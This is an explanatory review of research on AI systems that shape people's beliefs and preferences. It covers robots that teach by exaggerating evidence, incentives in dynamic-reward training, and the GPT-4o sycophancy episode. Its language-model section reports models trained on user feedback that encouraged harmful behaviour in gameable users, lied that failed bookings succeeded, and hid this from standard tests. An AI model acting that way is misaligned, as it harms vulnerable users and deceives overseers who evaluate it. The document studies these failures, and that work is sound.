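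But this formula uses only the sum of the goal and the estimated shortfall, so a command of 1.1 would fit equally well if the person had decided to stop 0.1 further along. Tian and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by deciding beforehand what can change. In the physics experiments the person's goal is known, and in the goal and preference experiments the person's understanding of the physics is accurate. The fitted model therefore cannot be used to tell whether a belief or a preference changed, because its designers have already chosen which one can. This is a practical case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

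### Fitting the learning rule

Tian and colleagues represent $f_L$ with a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. They look for the network weights $\phi$ and the starting belief that make the recorded commands most probable:

$$\max_{\phi,\,\theta_H^0}\ \sum_{\text{demonstrations}}\ \sum_t \log P(u_H^t\mid x^t;\theta_H^t),\qquad \theta_H^{t+1}=f_L^{\phi}(\theta_H^0,x^{0:t+1},u_H^{0:t}).$$

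Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their recurrent networks by the same criterion but assigned no meaning to the networks' internal state. This model outputs an estimate of something specific, such as the shortfall.

The calculation is too slow to do exactly. Whenever the belief changes, so does the best way to act, and a computer would have to solve a new planning problem for every moment of every demonstration. Tian and colleagues simplify it with a linear-quadratic approximation, in which the arm's movement is linear and the person's costs are quadratic:

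$$x^{t+1}\approx Ax^t+Bu_H^t,\qquad r_H\approx -x^{T}Qx-u_H^{T}Ru_H.$$

$A$ and $B$ describe how the arm moves, $Q$ penalises distance from the target, and $R$ penalises effort. The best command then has a known formula, $u_H^*=-Kx$, with

$$K=(R+B^{T}PB)^{-1}B^{T}PA,\qquad P=A^{T}PA-A^{T}PBK+Q.$$

The matrix $P$ gives the total future penalty of starting from each position. In one dimension, with $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$ all equal to 1, $K$ is 0.62, so the person commands a move of 62% of the remaining distance. If they think the arm responds only half as strongly ($B=0.5$), $K$ rises to 0.78. Stronger commands therefore indicate that the person believes the arm is sluggish. The person's actual commands follow a bell curve around the best one, so the likelihood and its slope with respect to the belief both have exact formulas. This lets the researchers train the transformer with ordinary gradient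 methods.

### The robot's planning problem

In a planning problem, the state is whatever the planner needs to predict what happens next. Here it contains both the arm's position and the person's internal parameter, $s=(x,\theta_H)$. At each step the person picks a command by the choice rule, the arm moves, and the fitted learning rule updates $\theta_H$. The robot looks for the policy

$$\pi_R^*=\arg\max_{\pi_R}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_R(s^t,u_R^t,u_H^t;\theta^*)\Big],$$

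where $u_R$ is the robot's own command and $\theta^*$ is the value that the designers treat as correct. The arm executes the average of the two commands, which gives the robot a way to change what the person sees.

For teaching, the reward is

$$r_R=-\|\theta_H-\theta^*\|^2-\|u-u_H\|^2.$$

The first term penalises error in the person's belief, and the second penalises any difference between the executed command $u$ and the one the person gave. The robot therefore gains by intervening early if that makes the belief accurate sooner. M-FOS also planned over a learner's changing state, but its reward counted only points in the game, while this robot can be rewarded directly for the accuracy of the person's belief.

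The fastest way for a robot to teach a person can involve misleading evidence. Suppose the true shortfall is 0.15, and the person starts by assuming there is none. After each move, they shift their estimate a fifth of the way toward the shortfall they just saw. Without the robot's help, their estimate after three moves is 0.073. If the robot doubles the visible shortfall to 0.30, the estimate reaches 0.146 after three moves. The robot then has to stop exaggerating, because a fourth such move would raise the estimate to 0.177, above the true value.

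This works only if the person attributes everything they see to the motor. The model assumes this by having the person plan as if the robot's command were zero. Tian and colleagues say this assumption suits people who are doing the task alone or do not realise how the robot is guiding them. Someone who knew about the doubling could halve what they saw, and would then learn no faster than without help.

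### Simulated beliefs about physics

In the first simulations, artificial operators knew the task but misjudged the machine. One task was to keep a lunar lander upright, and the other was to guide a robot arm with a faulty motor. For each, the researchers fitted the learning rule to 50 demonstrations. The basic simulated learner updated its belief by

$$\theta_H^{t+1}=\theta_H^t+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_H}P(u^t\mid x^t;\theta_H^t).$$

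The learner adjusted its belief so that the command just executed, which came partly from the robot, looked like a better choice. A second type of learner did the same but ignored small gradients.

As the fitted model got better at predicting the operators' commands, its estimates of their hidden beliefs became more accurate. A robot that planned with the fitted rule taught about as well as one given the true rule, and it corrected the operators' beliefs much faster than practice alone or random interference did. It usually stopped intervening once the belief was accurate enough. The exception was the arm with the learner that ignored small gradients, where the robot kept pushing because small corrections taught the learner nothing.

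### Simulated goals and preferences

In the next two simulations, the operators understood the arm accurately, but their objective could change. In one, a person wants to put an object in one of three trays and has not noticed that only one has enough room. In the other, the person prefers to move the gripper straight toward a cup, although grasps succeed more often if the gripper first moves above the cup and then down.

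The robot's reward did not include the person's goal or preference. It penalised effort, overriding the person, and poor performance by the designers' standard. Tian and colleagues compared a robot that planned with the fitted learning rule with one that assumed people never change. The first pushed hard at the start, the person's objective moved toward the robot's, and less help was needed afterwards. The second never pushed hard enough to change the objective and ended up carrying out the person's commands. The first robot changed what the person wanted as a means to better performance, though it was not rewarded for the change itself.

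The simulated people were easy to persuade, however. One type held probabilities over possible goals and updated them by

$$b^{t+1}(\theta_H)\propto P(u^t\mid x^t,\theta_H)\,b^t(\theta_H).$$

The simulated person infers their own goal from the arm's movements. Suppose there are only two trays, and the person is initially 80% inclined toward the left one. If the arm makes a movement that would be four times as likely for someone aiming right, the split becomes 50–50. A second such movement makes it 80% in favour of the right tray. The calculation does not include which tray has room. A real person might look into the tray, or pull back harder. The simulation shows that a planner can use this kind of susceptibility, but the researchers built it into the simulated person.

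The same equations would move the person to the full tray if the designers entered that as $\theta^*$. A designer could also enter a false value for the motor's shortfall, but anyone could expose that error by measuring the motor, and the person would probably notice it when using the arm alone. No such measurement can settle whether a preference for a straight path is correct. The person may have reasons for it, such as keeping the gripper clear of a lamp, and judging a change to it requires deciding which of their preferences should count.

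The tray is a mixed case. If the person wants any tray with room, they have a false belief about the trays, and telling them which one is empty would change their choice without changing what they value. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe their simulated people as having a fixed reward and changing subgoals, but add that robots will often fail to represent that distinction.

Their experiments did not try to change real people's preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) provides some evidence that AI use can change them. Its participants talked with an AI daily for a month. The share who preferred AI for personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned to discuss such matters, and went from 20.2% to 19.0% among those assigned other topics. But participants may have found the AI more helpful than they expected, which would be a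 change in belief rather than preference.

### Ten people and a robot arm

In the study with real people, 12 participants first practised on a seven-jointed robot arm without help, and the researchers fitted the learning rule to their commands. Ten others then used hand gestures in front of a webcam to steer the arm, trying to trace a diamond through four points on a table. Software made the arm drift in one of two directions. Each participant faced one drift with the teaching robot and the other alone, in varying order, with three attempts of about a minute in each condition.

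The researchers could not observe beliefs directly, so they measured the squared distance between each command and the best command for the arm's true physics. Participants' commands were significantly closer to the best ones when the robot taught them ($F(1,19)=12.943$, $p=0.001$). The robot exaggerated the drift at first, which pushed the arm off the diamond path, but these participants then followed the path more closely than those practising alone.

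Participants did not notice the benefit. Their survey answers showed no significant difference in how well they thought they performed ($p=0.689$) or how well they understood the arm ($p=0.299$). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to feel a difference. Their understanding may also have improved less than their commands did. The robot could still intervene while the researchers measured those commands, and participants never repeated the task without its intervention. A more accurate belief is the most likely reason their actions changed, but the study did not test whether that belief lasted.

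The fitted rule also described an average learner. Tian and colleagues warn that if people have a consistent bias that the choice rule omits, such as planning only a moment ahead, the transformer will compensate by misestimating their beliefs. The robot could then influence them in unintended ways.

### Teaching that outlasts the help

Later experiments tested people after the assistance ended. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) taught novices to drive a simulated racing car. Their system compared each person's driving with and without assistance to find the skill that improved most with help. It then took over most of the other controls while the person practised that skill. In unassisted laps afterwards, coached drivers had improved by 29 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for drivers who had practised alone. One participant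 reported noticing no improvement during the coaching but steering better afterwards, which fits the survey result in the arm study.

In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe linear-quadratic models of a learner as a strong assumption and do not use one. Their method scores each situation by how much better a person is expected to do with help than without it, and steers the person toward situations where this gap is large. Sixty people learned racing or parallel parking with this method, with ordinary assistance, or alone. In racing, the method improved lap times after practice about five times as much as ordinary assistance did. Practising alone improved lap times even more, but with over twice as many collisions. The method does not need to predict how a person's beliefs will change, but it relies on the gap being a good sign of what the person is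 ready to learn.

The effects of training can last for months. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) used feedback based on robots' performance to train novices to give demonstrations that robots learn well from. Two months later, with no further practice, the success rate of robots taught by the trained participants was 24 percentage points higher on a new obstacle-avoidance task. The study had only 20 participants, and its results do not show whether the improvement came from better understanding or a well-practised habit.

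### When people learn about the robot

People also learn how a robot behaves, and they may use that knowledge against it. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator met an autonomous car 36 times. The car was designed to slow them down, on the assumption that they would always respond to its moves in the same way. This worked at first, but by the end, people online passed the car more often and those in the simulator drove further. The simulator drivers had practised to an expert level beforehand, so improved driving skill is unlikely to explain why they drove further.

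Sagheb and colleagues then put the person's changing picture of the robot into the planning problem. In one version, a drone's reward became

$$R_R+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\phi),$$

where $R_R$ is its reward for the task, $\phi$ is the person's belief about what the drone is trying to achieve, and the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how uncertain that belief is. The teaching robot gained by making a belief accurate, while this one gained by preventing the person from forming a definite belief. Over 25 crossings with each of 11 people, the drone backed away less than one that used a fixed model of people. In a further study, 20 drivers made less progress against a car that planned over their long-term adaptation than against a fixed-model car, even when the latter's movements included random noise. They also found the adaptive car harder to predict.

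Keeping people uncertain can make them uncomfortable and less trusting. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove through 20 merges with each of three versions of a car. The predictable, accommodating version received a median trust rating of 5 out of 7, but drivers increasingly took advantage of it. The version that kept them guessing made them yield more and received a 2 for both trust and comfort. A third version switched between the two approaches and held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one, with ratings of 3 for trust and 4 for comfort. It behaved predictably some of the time because its score included a term for trust. The designers set that term to zero in the unpredictable version, so the drivers' discomfort did not affect its score.

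## Ordinary training on users whose preferences can change

The robot that taught people to control a mechanical arm had a model of how they learned, and its designers rewarded it for correcting the learners' beliefs. A recommender system or chatbot usually has no such model, and the company that trains it usually rewards clicks, ratings or return visits. Such a system may still learn to steer its users, because one way to get more approval is to change what people approve of. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out when ordinary training rewards such a change.

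### A reward function that the AI can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats its task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible situations, the available actions, a rule for how each action changes the situation, and a reward function that scores every step and never changes. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), adds the person who does the scoring:

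$$M=\langle \mathcal S,\Theta,\mathcal A,\mathcal T,R_\theta\rangle,\qquad (s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim\mathcal T(\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

$\mathcal S$ is the set of situations, and $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions the AI can take. The person's cognitive state is $\theta$, $\Theta$ is the set of all states they could reach, and $R_\theta$ gives the scores they would award in state $\theta$. The transition rule $\mathcal T$ describes how both the situation and the person's cognitive state change, so an action can change the scores the person would award.

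In the main example, an AI can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob objects at first, so the first showing scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his original state. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0. If every showing counts as Bob sees it at the time, $H$ showings in a row earn

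$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2).$$

The planning horizon is the number of steps whose rewards the AI counts. At any horizon above two steps, an AI that maximises Bob's current approval does best by influencing him at every step. The total depends heavily on which Bob does the scoring:

| Showings in a row | Scored by Bob as he is at each step | Scored by the original Bob | Scored by the converted Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
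| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

No policy is best for both the original and the converted Bob, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. They also point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. If the showings were piano lessons that a child hated at first and later loved, many people would side with the later self.

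A cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Bob may care about the truth as much as before but now believe the theories. That would be a change in belief rather than preference, but a DR-MDP treats the two alike.

### Scoring by the original preferences

One apparent remedy is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. The AI would then leave the original Bob alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would keep showing him the theories and draw him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because a locked-in Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

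Scoring an AI by a person's original preferences can even reward it for moving the person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then dislikes it and would score each further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

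### How far ahead the AI plans

A longer horizon gives an AI time to carry out influence that takes many steps and to make up any reward it loses in the process. Carroll and colleagues proved a general result for cases in which a person can change once, permanently and predictably. If the AI can get more reward per step on average after the change than it ever could without it, then influencing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, even if the advantage is tiny. For example, if causing the change loses 100 points of reward and then adds one point per step, the AI makes up the loss after about 100 steps.

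No choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people, because short horizons reward other kinds of influence than long ones do. Clickbait gets clicks today but makes users trust the service less later, so an AI rewarded only for today's clicks will favor it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues then compared eight rules for deciding whose evaluation should count:

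| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any objections they had before they changed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop further, and can still reward unwanted influence |
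| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the AI leaves their development unaltered | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Rewards clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

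Training a recommender system to maximise total engagement resembles using real-time reward. The usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles using final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them. With final reward, converting Bob yields more reward than not converting him, even at a horizon of one step.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, permits a policy $\pi$ only if every reachable version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction:

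$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta.$$

$EU_\theta$ is the expected total score by the standards of version $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, the AI picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Bob's original self objects to every showing, so the AI can only do nothing.

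These toy examples prove only that each objective can fail, but the failures occur even when the designer fully knows the person's reward functions and how they change. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which version of a person to serve.

### Implicit and explicit shaping

A LOLA agent's gradient includes a term for its effect on the learner's next update. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such term. A basic version follows the gradient

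$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{k=t}^{H-1}r_k\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$. Each action gets credit for all the reward that follows it. If the first showing wins Bob over and he approves of the next nine, their rewards count in favour of the first one, although nothing in the formula describes Bob. With explicit shaping, the designers build the influence into the calculation. Here the influence is implicit in the rewards.

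M-FOS falls between the two. Its designers wanted it to shape naive learners, but PPO, one of the algorithms they trained it with, is ordinary reinforcement learning. It became a shaper mainly because its reward covered 100 of the learner's updates. A company that trained a chatbot on months of each user's behaviour would set up a similar problem, whether or not it meant to.

Implicit shaping depends on trial and error, so training can miss influence that would pay. Suppose an AI cannot tell whether Bob has changed, and shows him a theory with the same probability $p$ at each of three steps. Its expected total is

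$$400p^2-300p.$$

This falls as $p$ rises from 0 to 0.375 and increases after that. An AI that starts at $p=0.1$ will therefore learn to leave Bob alone, while one that starts at $p=0.5$ will learn to influence him every time. Even with a very long horizon, the turning point falls only to about 0.25. A planner with an accurate model of Bob would find the rewarding sequence from any starting point. An AI that could at least recognise when Bob had been converted would also have an easier task, because it could learn to keep him converted before it learned that converting him is worthwhile.

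### Short-sighted learners and an outer loop

A developer might try to prevent such influence by training the AI to maximize only its reward at the present step. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* how this can fail. They call an incentive hidden if a learning method would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. Short-sighted training can hide an incentive to change users without removing it, and adding another layer of training can then reveal it.

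In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current score by half a point and raises its next score by a full point, so it earns 0 per round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. The agent's learning rule counts only the current round, and the researchers wanted it to defect. Without a second layer of training, it almost always defected.

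Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05 per round, while one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. The outer loop therefore tends to copy the cooperators, although each agent's own learning still pushes it to defect. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, even though the researchers had not changed the rewards or told any agent to consider the future.

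Even without an outer loop, Q-learning agents, again with no weight on future reward, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. They usually repeated their last move, so they tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher, and overestimated the value of cooperating.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender with simulated users. They scored the recommender on how accurately it predicted which article a user would click. By design, showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The outer loop improved accuracy and also made users' interests drift faster and further. This extra drift appeared only when accuracy exceeded 60%. The mix of users also changed, usually until only one type remained. Losing the other users made clicks easier to predict without changing anyone's preferences,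 so a platform that looked only at its average user could wrongly conclude that users' preferences had changed when some users had simply left.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents among copies of the environment, so that no agent benefited from its own earlier moves. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

In forum comments under the name micahcarroll, Micah Carroll, the lead author of the DR-MDP paper, distinguishes accidental side effects on users from influence that an objective rewards. The sleep reminders that kept people awake on a Chinese video platform look accidental, since the recommender ranked each video by the viewer's immediate response. If the platform had then chosen among several recommenders by comparing how much people watched eight weeks later, this outer loop would have favoured the same effect.

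### Language models and simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what language models learn from users' approval. They started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training. Other language models simulated the users in conversations of one or two turns and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the top sixteenth of conversations and a thumbs-down to the bottom sixteenth, trained the model on these labels, and repeated the process.

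When all the simulated users could reward bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. As a therapist, it encouraged drug use, violence and theft in users who wanted to hear that these were fine. As a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed, it told users their booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. Training also worsened the behaviour of Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

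The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Tests that average over many ordinary prompts can easily miss harm to 2% of users.

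A critic objected that the paper's abstract was misleading, because the model had not worked out which users to target, since their profiles already described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Carroll conceded that these descriptions were a poor design choice, and that an early version had misused the word "scheming". But he argued that calling a user gullible is different from telling a model to manipulate them, and that a safety-trained model would at first be more careful with such a person. The critic also cited an earlier study in which models tampered with their own rewards in only 7 of 36,000 cases. Carroll guessed that his models found harmful strategies more easily because small changes in their replies already earned higher ratings.

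Follow-up experiments partly answered the objection. In one, the only difference between the profiles was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles had called them gullible. In another, the two groups opened their conversations identically, so the model had to tell them apart from what they said next. It ended up behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

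However, half the users in these follow-ups were gameable. If the same rates held with 2% gameable users, 1,000 conversations would include 15 harmful ones with gameable users and 196 with other users, most of whom would react badly. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to depend on the mix of users. The evidence that a model can target a tiny minority therefore comes from cases where a profile identified them. In a forum post of the same title, they suggest that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. If so, a service with hundreds of millions of users would have many gameable users to learn from, and its stored memories of past chats could supply the profiles.

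The countermeasures worked poorly. Harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model screen out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking, and the screening model often failed to catch this.

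### Pleasing a user and changing one

Williams and colleagues call what their models learned "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering" because "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting effect on users, such as a change in their preferences. The model learned what would please the simulated therapy users, but it could not change what they liked because they rated replies according to fixed prompts.

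One set of conversations came closer to steering. Simulated users asked whether they should try something risky, such as smoking or online gambling, and another model estimated how likely they were to do it after reading the reply. The trained chatbot left out the drawbacks, and users took the risk far more often, most likely because they had a false picture of the consequences. But the researchers had designed the simulation so that users who took the risk enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, an assumption they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to 10 turns, where slower influence might be rewarded, but training was too unstable to produce more harm than it did with short conversations.

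In a DR-MDP, pleasing and changing are separate parts of a rise in approval. Suppose a user in state $\theta_0$ rates reply $a$, and later, in state $\theta_1$, rates reply $b$. The difference is

$$R_{\theta_1}(b)-R_{\theta_0}(a)=\underbrace{R_{\theta_0}(b)-R_{\theta_0}(a)}_{\text{pleasing}}+\underbrace{R_{\theta_1}(b)-R_{\theta_0}(b)}_{\text{changing}}.$$

For example, a user might at first rate frank replies 6 and flattering ones 8. The company switches to flattery, and a month later the user rates it 9. Two points of the three-point rise come from giving the user replies they already preferred, and one comes from a change in their preferences. The company records only the rise from 6 to 9.

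The company could separate the two by asking users to rate the same set of old replies before and after the month, and comparing their ratings with those of users it had randomly assigned to a frank chatbot. Even then, the extra point might reflect a new belief that flattering replies are more accurate rather than a change in preference.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A much larger case of training on approval came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version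 on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. The newsletter Interconnects suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer. Using paid raters to judge other people's conversations would make this less common. Paid raters can also be fooled, but as Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually has no information about them and so cannot target their individual weaknesses.

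The release decision resembled Krueger and colleagues' outer loop. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between replies and how they used the product. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and launched the update because the trial users seemed to like it. A company that repeatedly chooses models this way selects for whatever raises approval during the trial, including any influence on users that works quickly enough to show up.

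Earlier that week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, just as a longer horizon discourages clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues' analysis, it could also reward influence that builds slowly. For example, someone who has gradually come to rely on a chatbot for reassurance may report being very satisfied with it.

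The episode is good evidence that training on approval can make a widely used model more sycophantic. OpenAI reported no measurements of users before and after the update, so the episode is not evidence that the model changed their preferences.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closer to showing a change in users. In its month-long trial, people assigned to discuss personal matters with an AI became more likely to prefer AI for such conversations. The trial compared conversation topics, not training methods, so it does not show that any company's training caused the shift. But if people who prefer to confide in an AI also return to it more often, a company that selects models by return visits after a month will favour those that most increase this preference.

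## When shaping a learner is manipulation

A company could discover that its chatbot changes users' preferences and still not know whether the chatbot has manipulated them. People usually call influence manipulative when it is neither honest persuasion nor outright coercion, but philosophers disagree about what else the word requires.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), last revised in March 2026, describes several competing accounts. One is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Conditioning would be a clear case if it worked on people as well as is commonly believed. But guilt trips, which most people call manipulative, give the target something to think about. If the definition instead covers every non-rational influence, graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview count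 as manipulation.

In a related account, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection well, but it doesn't fit a teenager nagging a parent for a phone, because the nagging is not hidden.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as Iago does with Othello's jealousy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and says it handles cases that the first two cannot, but argues that it still fails. Nagging and peer pressure, for example, need not involve any trick. They fit a fourth account, on which manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that they would be upset if a patient refused a drug. Most philosophers who describe manipulation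 this way mean only that some manipulation is pressure.

Recent work on manipulation looks for a link between trickery and pressure, which have little obviously in common. Robert Noggle proposes that both induce mistakes, because people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement. Michael Klenk proposes that manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator uses a method without caring whether it helps the other person see a reason to go along. Klenk's account suits algorithms best, since it doesn't require a plan to mislead anyone.

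### Four criteria for AI systems

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, organise the question around incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the person's behaviour or state of mind. In the game of messages and answering time, Alice's $x$ changes Bob's $y$, which changes her payoff. An incentive does not guarantee manipulation, because a poorly trained system may never act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, as when a language model imitates manipulative text from the internet.

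Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it is conscious. One test is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. LOLA passes this test because, if Bob's learning stopped responding to $x$, the shaping term would vanish and Alice would return to $x=0$. A stricter definition also requires that the system can observe the result it brings about. By this definition, the adversary that reordered shapes to cause extra errors had no intent when it faced real people, because it received no information about their responses, even though its designers had trained it to cause those errors.

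Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. People who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. On this view, the bar game, whose players could not see the machine adjusting its policy, is a better candidate for manipulation than open extortion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

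Under one proposal, a system's action harms a person if the person would have been better off on balance without it. This test is easy to apply in the original game, because Bob's payoff function never changed and steering lowered his payoff from 0 to −0.5. It is harder to apply when steering changes the standard used to compare the two outcomes.

### A taste, a habit and a belief

Suppose $x$ is the kind of content in a video feed, measured from what the feed used to show, and $y$ is the kind the viewer likes best. The viewer's satisfaction is

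$$-\tfrac12(y-x)^2.$$

With each update, the taste $y$ moves halfway toward the content $x$, just as Bob's answering time moved toward the number of messages. The company earns $y-\tfrac12x^2$, perhaps because viewers with the new taste buy more. A shaper that takes every later update into account sets $x$ to 1, and the taste moves toward 1.

| | Content at 0 | Content at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old taste ($y=0$)** | 0 | −0.5 |
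| **New taste ($y=1$)** | −0.5 | 0 |

After the steering, the viewer's satisfaction is 0 by the new taste and −0.5 by the old one. The algebra gives no reason to prefer either taste as the standard, so the test for harm has no single answer. The steering lowered the viewer's satisfaction by 0.5 if measured by the old taste, but raised it by 0.5 if measured by the new one. If each outcome is measured by the taste the viewer would have in it, satisfaction is 0 with or without the steering.

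Now let $y$ be how often the viewer opens the app at night without thinking, and $x$ the number of notifications, both measured as changes from their old levels. The viewer would still rather open the app as rarely as before, so satisfaction is $-\tfrac12y^2$. As the habit grows to 1, satisfaction falls to −0.5. The viewer's values have not changed, so the old and new standards for judging this outcome are the same.

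Finally, let $x$ be the quality of the late-night videos and $y$ the viewer's estimate of it, so that $-\tfrac12(y-x)^2$ measures accuracy. The company raises the quality to 1, and the estimate rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, and so on toward 1. The numbers are the same as in the taste example, but here there is no reason to judge the viewer by the old standard, because an estimate of 0 is now wrong and therefore scores −0.5.

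The main accounts treat these cases differently:

| Manipulation as | Taste moves toward the content | Habit forms | Belief becomes truer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bypassing reason** | Yes, if mere exposure moved it | Yes | No, if the viewer learned from evidence |
| **Hidden influence** | If the viewer could not easily notice | If the viewer could not easily notice | If the viewer could not easily notice |
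| **Trickery** | Only if the new taste is faulty | Doubtful, since a habit need not involve a faulty belief or desire | No, unless the truth misleads |
| **Pressure** | If keeping the old taste is costly | If ignoring the notifications is costly | Not by itself |

The speed of the change affects how easily the viewer could notice it. A sudden jump in content from 0 to 1 lowers satisfaction by 0.5 at once. If the company moves the content by 0.1 at a time, the viewer ends up in the same place, but their taste never trails the content by more than 0.2 and satisfaction never falls below −0.02.

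How much pressure a learner is under depends on their alternatives. Someone who kept the old taste would lose half a point every round if they had no other source of videos, but they could leave if there were a rival service.

Giving someone a true belief can also be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. Under Klenk's account, even the improved videos would be manipulation if the company didn't care whether they gave the viewer a reason to watch. That seems too strict when the viewer has learned something true and useful. The habit is the clearest case of manipulation among the three, because the viewer is worse off by their own unchanged standard and never weighed a reason for the change.

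### Does the mathematics measure manipulation?

The LessWrong essay on opponent shaping argues that the framework gives researchers a way to measure manipulation, which is otherwise a vague fear. It proposes varying how much weight a shaper gives to influencing the other player and how accurately it models that player, then observing how far the shaper can steer the player.

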